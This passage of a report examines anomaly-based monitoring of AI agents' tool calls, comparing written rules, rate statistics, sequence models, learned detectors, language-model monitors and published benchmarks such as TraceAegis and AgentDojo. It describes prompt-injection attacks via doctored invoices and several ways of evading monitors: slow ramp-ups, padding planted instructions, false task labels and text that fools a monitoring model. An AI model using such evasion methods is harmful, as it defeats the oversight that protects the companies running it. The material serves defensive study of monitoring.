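The comparison doesn't depend on what the calls do. The new run contains 18 pairs of calls that are at most three places apart. Four of those pairs, such as one `open` directly after another, never occur at the same distance in the normal run, so the mismatch is 4/18, or 22%.

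The main test used sendmail, a program that delivers email. The researchers sent 112 test messages covering as many normal uses as possible, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs (using a window of six calls). They then ran four successful attacks, three on sendmail and one on a printing program. Between 0.3% and 4.2% of the pairs in those runs were unfamiliar. The normal messages produced no mismatches, but the researchers had added every mismatch from those messages to the baseline, so this result doesn't show how often real mail would trigger false alarms.

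Forrest and colleagues argue that the method should work for many programs because their code is fixed and makes its calls at fixed places. With an AI agent, the method works only to the extent that the model's choices are regular.

Companies later used products called user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) to monitor staff accounts, servers and other machines. Some vendors have extended these products to AI agents. Exabeam (2025) announced that its software would analyse records from Google's agent products, and described agents as "digital insiders". Like staff, agents have legitimate access that they can misuse. But Sharif estimates that agents produce between ten and a thousand times as many events as people do, and agents lack many of the habits that make people predictable.

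### Written rules

The simplest baseline is a list that somebody writes in advance. For the invoice agent it could be:

```
GET   /invoices/{id}     allowed
GET   /suppliers/{id}    allowed
POST  /payments          allowed if the amount is at most £10,000
                         and this task has already fetched the supplier
anything else            alarm
```

Rules like these work from the agent's first day, because they need no past traces. They catch a payment that skips the supplier lookup or an attempt to export the supplier list. When the monitor raises an alarm, it can also report which rule the agent broke. A rule about the order of calls works only if the monitor has the task's trace.

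Forrest and colleagues describe researchers who, before the work on sendmail, wrote formal specifications of the system calls that privileged programs could make. Forrest's group preferred to learn from examples because that avoids having to work out a specification from the code. An agent's choices aren't written in its code, so whoever writes the rules has to decide what the job requires.

Google's agent platform offers rules of this kind. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), its access policies, generally available since 31 August, can allow or deny a call based on the tool's name, whether the tool only reads data, the HTTP method and the URL path. A dry-run mode lets a company see which calls a policy would block before enforcing it. The notes don't mention conditions on the contents of a request, so the payments API would still need to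 enforce the £10,000 limit itself.

Rules cover only what their authors foresaw. The burst of forty £9,900 payments would break none of the rules above, as long as the agent looked up each supplier first. Somebody also has to keep updating the list, deciding whether to add each harmless new call, such as the exchange-rate lookup. Even so, written rules are the best starting point for an agent with a narrow job.

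### Counts and rates

A rate monitor counts something over a fixed period, such as payments per hour, and raises an alarm if the count is far above its usual level:

```
alarm if  x > m + k × s
```

The monitor raises an alarm when the current count exceeds the average of past counts by more than *k* standard deviations, where *k* is a number the operator chooses. A larger *k* means fewer alarms. Denning's paper proposed a test of this kind. One copy of the invoice agent averages 40 payments an hour with a standard deviation of about 6.3, so if *k* is 3, the monitor raises an alarm above about 59.

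How often the monitor flags a normal hour by mistake depends on how the counts are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, about one normal hour in 740 exceeds the limit. If the distribution is unknown, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 1/*k*² of the counts lie more than *k* standard deviations from the average, or at most one hour in nine for *k* = 3.

The standard deviation of 6.3 also depends on invoices arriving independently. Suppose they come in batches of ten instead, at an average of four batches an hour. The average is still 40 payments, but the standard deviation is now 20. With the limit still at 59, the monitor would raise an alarm whenever six or more batches arrived in an hour, which happens in about 21% of normal hours. Raising the limit to 40 + 3 × 20 = 100 would stop nearly all these false alarms, but an attacker could then add 60 payments in an average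 hour without triggering an alarm.

A better method is to compare payments with the work that should produce them. The invoice agent normally makes one payment per invoice, however busy it is, so forty payments without forty new invoices look wrong even at the end of the month.

Sharif's baselines include a measure of how concentrated payments are, which a total doesn't show either. He suggests the Herfindahl index, which the monitor calculates by squaring each recipient's share of the payments and adding the squares. If 40 payments are spread evenly over 20 suppliers, the index is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. If the agent then makes 40 more payments to one new account, that account's share is half, and the index rises to 0.5² + 20 × 0.025², or about 0.26.

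These measures are for detecting attacks that depend on volume. One bad payment among forty hardly changes any of them, so they will not detect it.

### New endpoints and similar agents

Another simple check keeps a list of every endpoint (an HTTP method and path) that an agent has called, and flags the first call to any other. The monitor has to treat `/suppliers/208` and `/suppliers/209` as the same endpoint, or it will flag the first call for every new supplier. This check would flag the invoice agent's first bulk export even if the agent made only one. It also helps catch intruders who are still exploring, since they are likely to try calls the agent has never made.

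A novelty check can't detect misuse of a familiar endpoint. If the monitor adds new endpoints to its list automatically, the check also flags only the first export to each one, and if nobody reads that alarm, every later export will pass. The company can apply the same check to payments by flagging the first one to each bank account, which would catch the doctored invoice that redirects a payment.

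Before treating new kinds of call as abnormal, the company should find out how often normal work produces them. Forrest and colleagues plotted the number of different patterns in sendmail's system calls against the length of the run. The curve rose steeply at first and was almost flat after about 3,000 calls. An operator can draw the same graph for an agent's API calls. If the curve is still rising after several months, the agent's normal work involves calling new endpoints, and most alarms triggered by them will be false.

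Comparing an agent with similar agents can prevent false alarms when the whole group becomes busier. Suppose the twenty copies of the invoice agent each make about 90 payments an hour at the end of the month. Each copy is then about eight standard deviations above its own average of 40, so a monitor that compares each copy's rate with its own average would raise twenty alarms. A monitor that compares the copies with each other would raise none, but it would still notice a copy that made 130 payments an hour, about four standard deviations above the rest. The monitor should compare each copy with the group's median, because one extreme copy can shift an average substantially but barely moves a median.

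This comparison fails when something affects the whole group. If a supplier sends the same doctored template to every department, or a faulty model update reaches all twenty copies at once, the agents will all misbehave in the same way and none will stand out. An agent could also claim to belong to a group with a wider range of normal behaviour, so Sharif requires a recognised authority to sign the list of members.

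### The order of the calls

Unlike counting, a sequence model considers the order of the calls in a trace. The simplest kind is a Markov chain, which Forrest and colleagues suggested as an extension of their method. For each call, it gives the probability of each possible next call, which the monitor estimates from past traces. If a supplier lookup immediately followed 9,000 of 10,000 invoice requests, its estimated probability after an invoice request is 0.90.

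Suppose the invoice agent's history gives these values:

```
invoice  -> supplier      0.90
supplier -> payment       0.80
payment  -> invoice       0.95
any unseen transition     0.001
```

The remaining 10% after an invoice covers other calls that the agent sometimes makes, such as fetching an exchange rate. An unseen transition gets a small probability instead of zero because it may still happen, and because the next step takes logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

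The monitor scores a trace by taking minus the natural logarithm of each transition's probability and averaging the results. A likely transition adds almost nothing, while an unseen one adds 6.91. The normal cycle, from an invoice to a supplier to a payment and on to the next invoice, scores

```
(0.105 + 0.223 + 0.051) / 3 = 0.13
```

Now suppose an attacker gets the agent to fetch an invoice and look up a supplier, then export the company's supplier list in bulk twice. Neither the step from a lookup to an export nor the step from one export to another has ever occurred, so the trace scores

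```
(0.105 + 6.908 + 6.908) / 3 = 4.64
```

These scores convert back into typical probabilities. A score of 0.13 corresponds to an average of about 0.88 per transition, and 4.64 to about 0.01. (The average here is the geometric mean.) The same table can score other traces from the invoice agent:

| What the agent does | Transitions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cycle | invoice → supplier → payment → invoice | 0.13 |
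| Exports the supplier list twice | invoice → supplier → export → export | 4.64 |
| Skips the lookup | invoice → payment → invoice | 3.48 |
| Pays twice for one invoice | invoice → supplier → payment → payment | 2.41 |
| Looks up the supplier, then pays the wrong account | invoice → supplier → payment → invoice | 0.13 |

A threshold of 1 would separate the first trace from the next three. The payment to the wrong account gets the same score as normal work because the score depends only on which endpoints the agent called, not on amounts or account numbers. Forrest and colleagues also ignored the details of each system call, and accepted that this would hide some intrusions.

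The scores depend on the value chosen for unseen transitions. If that value were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the export trace would score about 6.2. An operator therefore can't copy another company's threshold and has to set one by scoring many of the agent's own normal traces.

Averaging over too long a period is a more serious mistake. If the monitor scored a hundred normal cycles together with one skipped lookup, the result would be 0.15, hardly different from normal. Scoring each task separately avoids this, as does using the highest score in any short stretch of calls. Forrest and colleagues anticipated the problem, because most of the attacks they studied were very brief and a program on a live system runs indefinitely.

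A Markov chain also predicts each call from only the one before it. If the agent paid an invoice, fetched the same invoice again and paid it a second time, every transition would be normal. Models that use more of the preceding calls, including neural networks trained to predict the next call, can detect more but need more data. With ten endpoints there are 100 possible transitions. Using the previous three calls instead of one raises this to 10,000 sequences, most of which will be rare or absent even in a long history.

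### Learned detectors

The remaining statistical methods summarise each task or hour as a row of numbers, such as how many invoices the agent read, how many suppliers it looked up and how much it paid. Software then learns which rows are unusual, so nobody has to set a limit for each number.

An isolation forest does this by cutting up the data at random. It picks one column, picks a random value in that column's range, and divides the rows into those above and those below. It keeps dividing each part until every row is alone, then repeats the whole process many times. A row in the middle of a crowd takes many cuts to isolate, but an odd one takes few. The usual score is

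```
score = 2^(-h / c)
```

where *h* is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the row and *c* is the number expected for random data of the same size. For a sample of 256 rows, *c* is about 10.2. A row that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 scores about 0.76.

An isolation forest is fast and needs no examples of attacks. But it splits the data on one column at a time, so it is better at finding an extreme value than an unusual combination of ordinary values.

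Autoencoders are good at detecting such combinations. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each row into a few numbers and then rebuilds the row from them. Engineers train it on normal data, so it learns the relationships that usually hold and rebuilds a row badly if the row breaks them. The monitor uses the size of the error as the anomaly score.

A simple example shows why this works. Suppose each row contains the hourly numbers of invoices, lookups and payments, which are normally equal, and the network can keep only one number per row. It does best by keeping their average and using that to rebuild all three. A busy hour of 90, 90 and 90 is rebuilt with no error, although each count is far above its usual level. An ordinary-looking hour of 40, 20 and 40 is rebuilt as 33.3 three times, and the squared errors add up to about 267. The monitor would therefore flag the second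 hour, in which half the payments had no lookup, but not the first.

A network with too much capacity learns to rebuild almost any input, including attacks. If the training data already contains an attacker's calls, the network will treat them as normal. Neither method explains its alarms well. An alarm such as "Row 8,112 scored 0.76" gives an investigator little to start from, so the monitor should at least report which numbers contributed most to the score.

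### A language model that reads the trace

All the methods so far reduce calls to names and numbers. A language model can read the trace, including the text of the invoice, and judge whether the agent's actions make sense for the task. Without a rule written for each case, it could detect that a payment went to a different bank account from the one in the supplier's record, or that an invoice contains instructions addressed to a computer.

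Reading every trace takes a lot of computation, however. At 800 invoices an hour, day and night, the twenty copies produce 19,200 traces a day. If each trace takes 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the monitor has to read nearly 58 million tokens a day. Google reduces this load by using methods that need less computation to select what the model reads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that Google announced its Agent Anomaly Detection at the Cloud Next 26 conference. Agent Anomaly Detection runs alongside an older detector for known malicious activity, such as connections to addresses with a bad reputation, so Google combines the anomaly and misuse detection of the 1980s and 1990s.

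Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

- Statistical tests and small machine-learning models examine the records and pick out unusual sessions.
- A reasoning step reads those sessions, gives a verdict on each and explains it in ordinary language.
- A closer analysis examines individual tool calls in the session and the parameters the agent used.

The service looks for misuse of tools, abuse of an agent's privileges, faults that spread between agents, agents that abandon their assigned role, and runaway use of computing resources. Statistical tests select which sessions go on to the reasoning step. This keeps costs down, but later layers can't catch harmful sessions that the tests miss. If the tests select only half of the harmful sessions, the service can detect at most half. For example, the tests might miss a session in which an invoice redirects one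 payment of an ordinary size.

Google Cloud says the service works in "near real-time", though Infosecurity Magazine describes it as real-time. The analysis runs separately from the agent to avoid slowing it down, so a payment may go through before the analysis is finished.

The service also requires the agent to run on Google's platform, use a recent version of its Python development kit, and keep its logs in Google's US storage region. Those logs must contain the full text of the model's input and output, which a company worried about privacy would leave out. Customers have to request access through a form. Google's overview gives no accuracy figures.

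Another Google product, semantic governance policies, evaluates individual tool calls and can refuse them. By default it also tries to match calls to the user's intent, and Google Cloud warns that turning this off weakens protection against indirect prompt injection. For the invoice agent, this check should be better at stopping a supplier export than a redirected payment, because Priya did ask the agent to make a payment.

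The main weakness of a language model as a monitor is that it can fall for the same trick as the agent. The attacker might add another line to his invoice, saying that the finance director has approved the new account and that auditors can ignore the change. David C's warning about confusable deputies applies to the monitor too. The company could show the monitor the calls without the invoice text, which removes most of the attacker's influence but also hides the best evidence of the attack. It is safer to let the monitor raise alarms but never cancel an alarm raised by a written rule.

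### Why agents are hard to baseline

One agent may do several kinds of task. Suppose the accounts department also uses the invoice agent for reports, and each report reads 500 invoices in a row without paying any. If the agent produces one report for every 100 payments, a single baseline for both jobs will contain 499 steps from one invoice to another and 90 from an invoice to a supplier lookup. The step between invoices gets a probability of about 0.83, and the normal first step of a payment gets 0.15. Reading every invoice in the system, as an intruder might, would then look more normal than making a legitimate payment.

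Work also arrives in bursts, as with the batches of invoices. A login at three in the morning may be a reason to phone an employee, but an agent can work at any hour, so the time of its calls is informative only if it runs on a fixed schedule.

The worst problem is that an agent's behaviour can change overnight. If an upgraded model starts checking every supplier twice, the monitor has not seen one lookup follow another before, so the score for a normal task rises from 0.13 to 1.82. With a threshold of 1, all 800 tasks an hour raise an alarm. A small change to the agent's prompt can have the same effect. If another company runs the model, that company may update it without telling anyone.

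Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not handle changes in normal behaviour. They could postpone the problem because sendmail changed only when someone installed a new version or altered its settings.

### Baselines that follow the agent

A monitor can keep a separate baseline for each kind of task, so that reading 500 invoices is normal for a report but extremely odd for a payment. The task label must come from something the agent can't alter, such as the system that assigned the work. Otherwise an intruder could label his task a report and be judged against the looser baseline.

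The company should also relearn the baseline after each change of model, prompt or tools. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) describes two ways to learn a baseline: run the software through as many normal uses as possible, or record it in live use. For an agent, the first means replaying a stored set of invoices before the new version goes into service. This gives a clean baseline but can miss cases that nobody thought to store. Live records are more realistic but may already include an attack. The company should start with the replayed invoices, add live records as they come in, and rely on written rules in the meantime.

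An attacker must not be able to use relearning to make his own behaviour count as normal. Sharif requires a signed record of every deployment so that the monitor can distinguish a planned change from a sudden, unannounced one. The signature shows only that somebody meant to install the new version, not that its behaviour is safe.

An attacker could also increase one copy's payments slowly. At 1% a day, they would rise from 40 an hour to 98 after 90 days, and a monitor that compared each day with the one before would flag nothing. Sharif therefore requires two baselines, and recommends 24 hours and 90 days. By then, the 90-day average would be about 64 payments an hour, and the current rate would be roughly four standard deviations above it. A growing business could produce the same increase, so the monitor should also check whether the number of invoices has grown.

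Combining several signals makes an alarm more convincing. In Sharif's worked example, an online shop's agent normally handles 8 events a minute, makes payments of around $40 and uses one payment system 95% of the time. A malicious prompt gets it to attempt 15 payments of $5,000 in 30 seconds, to a new recipient, through a system it rarely uses. The rate, the recipient, the payment system and the mix of events are all abnormal, so the monitor recommends suspending the agent. However, this attack is so obvious that almost any one of these checks would have caught it.

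Combining the signals is the difficult part. Sharif uses a weighted score between 0 and 1 and leaves the weights to whoever builds the monitor. If four signals have equal weight, a call to a forbidden tool that scores 1.0 on one signal and 0.1 on the others totals only 0.325. A mildly odd call that scores 0.4 on all four would total more. A monitor therefore needs some rules that raise an alarm whatever the total score.

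Agreement between signals can be weaker evidence of abnormal behaviour than it seems, because the signals aren't independent. A new model can change an agent's pace, its tools and the order of its calls on the same day. If three signals were independent and each appeared in 1% of normal tasks, all three would appear together in only one normal task in a million.

### Abnormal is not the same as harmful

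These methods measure how unusual a call is, which is only a clue to whether it is harmful. In the sendmail experiments, about 1.8% of the pairs were unfamiliar during a harmless fault in which two accounts kept forwarding the same message to each other. The figure was 0.3% in one of the attacks, which let an outsider modify files on the machine. Any threshold low enough to catch that attack would also flag the fault.

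A better model would help with that pair, but some harmful acts leave nothing unusual for any model to detect. An employee at a genuine supplier might send an invoice for work the firm never did, at its usual price and in its usual format. The invoice agent would look up the supplier and pay the correct account, as it does every day, so this kind of monitor would miss the fraud. Sharif acknowledges that his own framework can't detect an agent that is malicious from the start and always stays within its baseline.

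The harm may also come from a combination of calls that are each permitted. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats this as a basic property of attacks on agents. In one of its examples, an agent reads a malicious document during a routine web search and stores some of the content in its long-term memory. Weeks later that memory influences an unrelated task, and neither event looks abnormal when it happens. A monitor that scores each task separately does not connect the two events, and a 24-hour baseline no longer includes the search by the time of the second.

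## How often are such monitors right?

A monitor can miss a harmful trace or flag a normal one. Its detection rate, often called recall, is the share of harmful traces it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of normal traces it flags. The people who read the alarms care most about precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends on both rates and on how common harmful traces are.

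Researchers have published at least a dozen evaluations of monitors for AI agents since May 2025. Most of the monitors score well on data that resembles their training data and much worse on other data.

### TraceAegis

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that needs only a gateway's record of an agent's tool calls and the replies. The researchers are at the National University of Singapore and the payments company Ant Group.

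One of their test agents recommends hospital departments to patients. It fetches a list of symptoms, asks another tool which departments suit them, then gets a checklist from each department. From normal traces, TraceAegis works out a level for every tool, here 1, 2 and 3. If orthopaedics comes before psychiatry in some traces and after it in others, the two go on the same level. TraceAegis then splits each trace into units that visit one tool per level:

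```
trace    symptoms -> recommend -> orthopaedics -> psychiatry
unit 1   symptoms -> recommend -> orthopaedics
unit 2   symptoms -> recommend -> psychiatry
```

A new combination of familiar departments therefore doesn't raise an alarm by itself.

Next, a language model turns each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges the rules for units with the same sequence of tools. When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis checks whether each of its units has occurred before. If they all have, the language model checks whether the details fit the rules. For the invoice agent, the first check would catch a payment that skipped the supplier lookup. The second could catch a payment to the wrong account, but only if the language model had written a rule about accounts.

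Liu and colleagues also built an agent that submits purchase requests at an imaginary car manufacturer. For each agent they collected 1,300 normal traces and made 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained new sequences of calls. To produce these, the researchers asked the agent to do something outside its job, such as searching for sensitive files, or had a tool return malicious instructions. The other half had familiar sequences but wrong details, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

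They compared TraceAegis with language models that judged the traces unaided:

| Monitor | Clinic: detected | Clinic: false positives | Procurement: detected | Procurement: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 77.7% | 5% | 75.7% | 4% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 3% | 93.3% | 7% |
| TraceAegis with Gemma 3 27B | 93.3% | 36% | 71.3% | 22% |

The paper gives no false-positive rates. The rates in the table follow from its precision and accuracy figures, which are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces.

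TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 found far more of the abnormal traces than DeepSeek-V3 alone. In the procurement test it also raised more false alarms, about 21 against 12, so it caught more there partly because it flagged more traces. With the smaller Gemma model, it raised too many false alarms to be useful. Without the levels, its accuracy with DeepSeek-V3 in the clinic test fell from 96.5% to 70.8%.

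Both agents follow a nearly fixed procedure, which makes their normal behaviour unusually easy to learn.

### New tasks, tools and models

TraceAegis learned normal behaviour from traces of the same two agents that Liu and colleagues used to test it, but agents in real use get new work. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much difference new work makes, using RAS-Eval, a public collection of 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions in MCP format, covering 80 tasks.

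Zavrak's main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked trace a higher score than a random normal one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. One detector used only the name of each tool, a fingerprint of the arguments and the length of the reply. It scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, but 0.640 when they didn't, because it had mostly learned which tools belonged to which task.

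Detectors that read the text of the arguments and replies performed much better on new tasks. The best, a method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.975, with a detection rate of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%. A company that masks the contents of its logs for privacy would get a score closer to 0.640.

Even with the text, some attacks were hard to find. One of Zavrak's neural networks caught 21 of the 57 attacks in which the attacker had altered only what the agent sent to a tool. An example of such an attack is changing only the account number in a normal payment. On ATBench, a second collection with 2,084 tools and mostly very short sessions, the best detector scored only 0.784, although Zavrak had trained it on other sessions from that collection. It caught 61.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 21.1% of the normal sessions.

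Detection is even harder when the agent's tools are new to the monitor. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces from fields such as email and banking, in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. A neural network that read the sequence of tool names scored 0.936 and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the normal traces. The researchers then hid every tool name in the test data, as if the company had replaced all its tools. The network's score fell to 0.674 and its false-positive rate rose to 73.7%. A much simpler detector that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830.

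Abbasi and colleagues partly remedied this by hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training. The network learned to work without the names, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, but its score still dropped to 0.794 when all the names were missing.

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on another benchmark, AgentDojo, where they scored between 0.47 and 0.52. AgentDojo contains recorded runs of agents under prompt injection, in settings that include banking and travel. The same methods scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when the researchers trained them on AgentDojo itself, so its runs contain a signal that detectors can learn, but it differs from the one in AgentDrift.

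The evidence is mixed on whether monitors stay accurate when an agent's language model changes. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) used 1,198 traces from six models to look for agents with hidden malicious behaviour. Its detectors were 92.7% accurate on the model they were trained on and 49.2% accurate on the others. Giving the detectors the model's name raised accuracy to 90.6%.

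*OpenClawBench* (2026) found a much smaller loss. Its detector's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.793 when the tested model was included in training and 0.767 when it was left out. The first set of detectors may have lost more because they relied heavily on timing, which varies a lot between models. Both experiments compared different models rather than following one agent through an upgrade, so a company should still retest its monitor whenever the model changes.

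### How realistic are the attacks?

Researchers have to make most of their attacks themselves, and a detector can learn to recognise their templates, which a real attacker will not use. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector that only counts words and short phrases. It scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, and 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the compromised traces and in none of the normal ones. In AgentDrift, the generator used a separate template for each category of trace, so even the number "2026" was a clue, occurring in 74% of the normal training traces but fewer than 5% of the attacked ones.

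One monitor worked on both benchmarks. AlignmentCheck, which Meta released as part of its LlamaFirewall software, uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's calls so far, whether the latest call serves a goal the user didn't set. The model isn't shown the replies from tools, so instructions hidden in an invoice can't reach it directly. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck's prompt with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDojo it detected 88.3% of the compromised traces and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the normal ones. However, Meta had evaluated the prompt on that benchmark and may have refined it there. On AgentDrift it wrongly flagged 31.3% of the normal traces.

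Attackers also adapt to detectors, but few tests allow for this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven earlier evaluations, including the one of TraceAegis, and found that only one did. In their own experiment, they added 1,200 characters of padding to the text where the attacker had planted instructions. The neural network's detection rate on AgentDrift fell from 68.2% to zero, because it had learned that attacked traces contain short replies. They didn't check whether an agent would still obey the padded instructions, but padding is easy for an attacker to try.

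Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions or wait for a trigger, such as the planted memory described earlier.

None of these papers reports an independent test on the ordinary traffic of a live system. Liu and colleagues came closest when they tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. Working in a sandbox, the company's own testers planted instructions in a file that the agent would fetch, which made it write its report before it had finished checking the code. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 abnormal sequences. The paper reports this as 94.3% accuracy, but it is a detection rate, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for this test.

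Vendors' figures deserve at least as much caution. A claim to detect 99% of attacks means little unless the vendor also publishes the false-positive rate and describes the normal traffic in the test.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 traces a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of harmful traces and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which is better than most of the detectors above achieved.

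```
true alarms     10 × 0.95       =  9.5
false alarms    99,990 × 0.01   ≈  1,000
precision       9.5 / 1,009.4   ≈  0.94%
```

Just under 1% of the alarms are correct. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. At three minutes each, the false alarms would take 50 hours a day, which is the work of more than six people. Most of them would rarely see a real attack.

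Even if the monitor caught all ten harmful traces, precision would rise to only 0.99%. With 9.5 true alarms, half of all alarms would be right only if there were also 9.5 false ones, which requires a false-positive rate of 9.5 / 99,990, or about 1 in 10,500.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in 2000. In general, if π is the share of traces that are harmful,

```
precision = π × detection rate
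            / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)
```

Published tests contain so many attacks that they don't show how much precision falls when attacks are rare. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, between 16% and 86% of the test traces were attacks or other anomalies. At 86%, a monitor that flagged every trace would have a precision of 86% and an F1 score of about 0.93. Precision and F1 scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if their tests contain the same share of anomalies.

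Detection and false-positive rates don't depend on that share, so they can show roughly what each detector would do with 10 harmful traces in 100,000:

| Detector and test data | Detected | False-positive rate | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 96.3% | 3.3% | 350 |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, procurement | 93.3% | 7.0% | 750 |
| Zavrak's decision trees, RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 770 |
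| Zavrak's decision trees, ATBench | 61.3% | 21.1% | 3,400 |
| Abbasi and colleagues' neural network, AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 660 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 430 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 3,600 |

The order of the rows in such a table means little, because each test used different attacks and a different definition of normal work. Abbasi and colleagues show how much that definition matters. With attacks at 2% of traces, one of their simpler detectors had a precision of 11.7% when all the harmless traces were ordinary, and 3.9% when they were all chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

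Some papers measure monitors per call instead of per trace, which makes a monitor look better than it is. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a monitor with a nominal flag rate of 5% per call flagged at least one call in 59% of the agents' episodes. An invoice agent that makes three calls per task would be flagged on a smaller share of its tasks, but a rate of 5% per call could still mean false alarms on 14% of them.

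*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower false-positive rate, below 1% on three benchmarks. Its detector learns only from normal traces and sets its threshold so that a chosen share of them would exceed it. Ordinary traces from another company might exceed that threshold more often. Abbasi and colleagues also note that the normal and abnormal traces in Skynet's tests came from different sources, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the sources apart. *AgentSpy* (2026) claims that its monitor, which watches an agent's system calls and network traffic, flags four of five categories of attack with no false alerts.

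A small test cannot show that a monitor's false-positive rate is very low. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* normal traces, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A monitor that raised none on the 300 normal traces in a TraceAegis test could therefore still have a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean a thousand false alarms a day. Supporting a claimed rate of 1 in 10,500 would require about 31,500 normal traces without a false alarm. A company can run this test on its own logs more easily than a researcher can, provided it is fairly sure that those logs contain no attacks.

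The calculation also assumes a day with few attacks. Monitors work best against large, careless attacks. If somebody sent the company a thousand doctored invoices at once, the same monitor would raise about 950 true alarms and 990 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be correct.

### Fewer alarms, more missed attacks

The analysts can sort the traces by score and read the top 50 each day instead of reading every alarm. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) recommends this for a related problem, agents that quietly fail to finish a task, because precision was low when failures were rare.

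In a simple model, the scores of normal and harmful traces follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the 95% and 1% in the example. The 50 highest-scoring traces would then include about seven of the ten harmful ones. Reviewers who read only those 50 would have a twentieth as many alarms to read, but would miss about three attacks a day instead of one every other day. A threshold at which half the alarms were right would catch only five or six of the ten. Real scores usually have more extreme values among the normal traces than a bell curve does, which makes the trade-off worse.

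Another option is to raise an alarm only if two monitors agree. If each has the same rates as before and their mistakes are independent, about 10 false alarms a day remain. Both monitors catch 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, of the attacks, so precision is about 47% and the company misses one attack a day. This is the best result in theory, but in practice an unusual, harmless task tends to trigger both monitors. If the second monitor also flags a tenth of the first one's false alarms, 100 remain and precision falls to about 8%.

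*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested detectors on company audit logs and left a sequence model out of its recommended set-up because the model added 1,425 false alarms a day. The paper suggests using it only with a separate alarm budget or when another detector backs it up. But requiring two monitors to flag the same event misses attacks that only one of them can detect. For example, a payment to the wrong account can look normal to a sequence model, so the attack would be missed if that model also had to flag it.

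The company could also monitor only the calls that can do serious damage. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 traces include a large payment, and eight of the ten harmful traces are among them. The monitor then raises about 50 false alarms and 7.6 true ones, a precision of 13%. It misses the other two harmful traces, which might be small frauds or thefts of data. Exporting the supplier list, for example, involves no payment but may be the most damaging thing the invoice agent could do.

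For calls that change something, a fixed rule may do better than an anomaly score. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested an agent that could make changes only after it had successfully recorded a verification step. The rule didn't apply to other calls. The agent made no unauthorised changes in 467 cases, compared with a rate of 4.3% without the rule, and completed its tasks as often as before. Such a rule can't detect a fraud that includes the required step.

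Asking a person to approve doubtful calls reduces the number of tasks a monitor wrongly blocks, but someone has to review those calls. *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) compared several defences on 38 harmless cases. Three defences referred every case to a person, and a fourth referred two thirds. The paper's own system referred none and let 97.4% through, but 38 cases are too few to estimate its error rate reliably.

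The remaining approach is to give each agent a narrower job. If one agent paid invoices and another wrote the reports, the monitor could use a stricter baseline for payments without flagging the reports. If this cut the false-positive rate in the example to 0.1%, the monitor would raise 100 false alarms a day and have a precision of about 9%. It would still miss fraud that stays within an agent's narrow job. It could also miss an attack spread over two agents if each did only what it normally does.

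Restrictions can also stop an agent from completing tasks. Another version of the agent in *Declarative Skills* divided each task into phases and allowed only certain actions in each. It completed 20% of its tasks, against 46% for the unrestricted agent, and its rate of unauthorised changes was 4.4%, almost the same as before.

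## What have real incidents with authenticated agents shown?

Researchers mostly test monitors on attacks they have made up, but in four incidents from 2025 and 2026 the credentials, the agents and the victims were real. The useful questions about each are whose credentials the caller used, which calls were out of pattern, who noticed and how soon, and whether mTLS or monitoring would have changed the outcome. The answer to the last question is always an inference, because nobody can rerun an incident with better controls.

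### Salesloft Drift: the copied token

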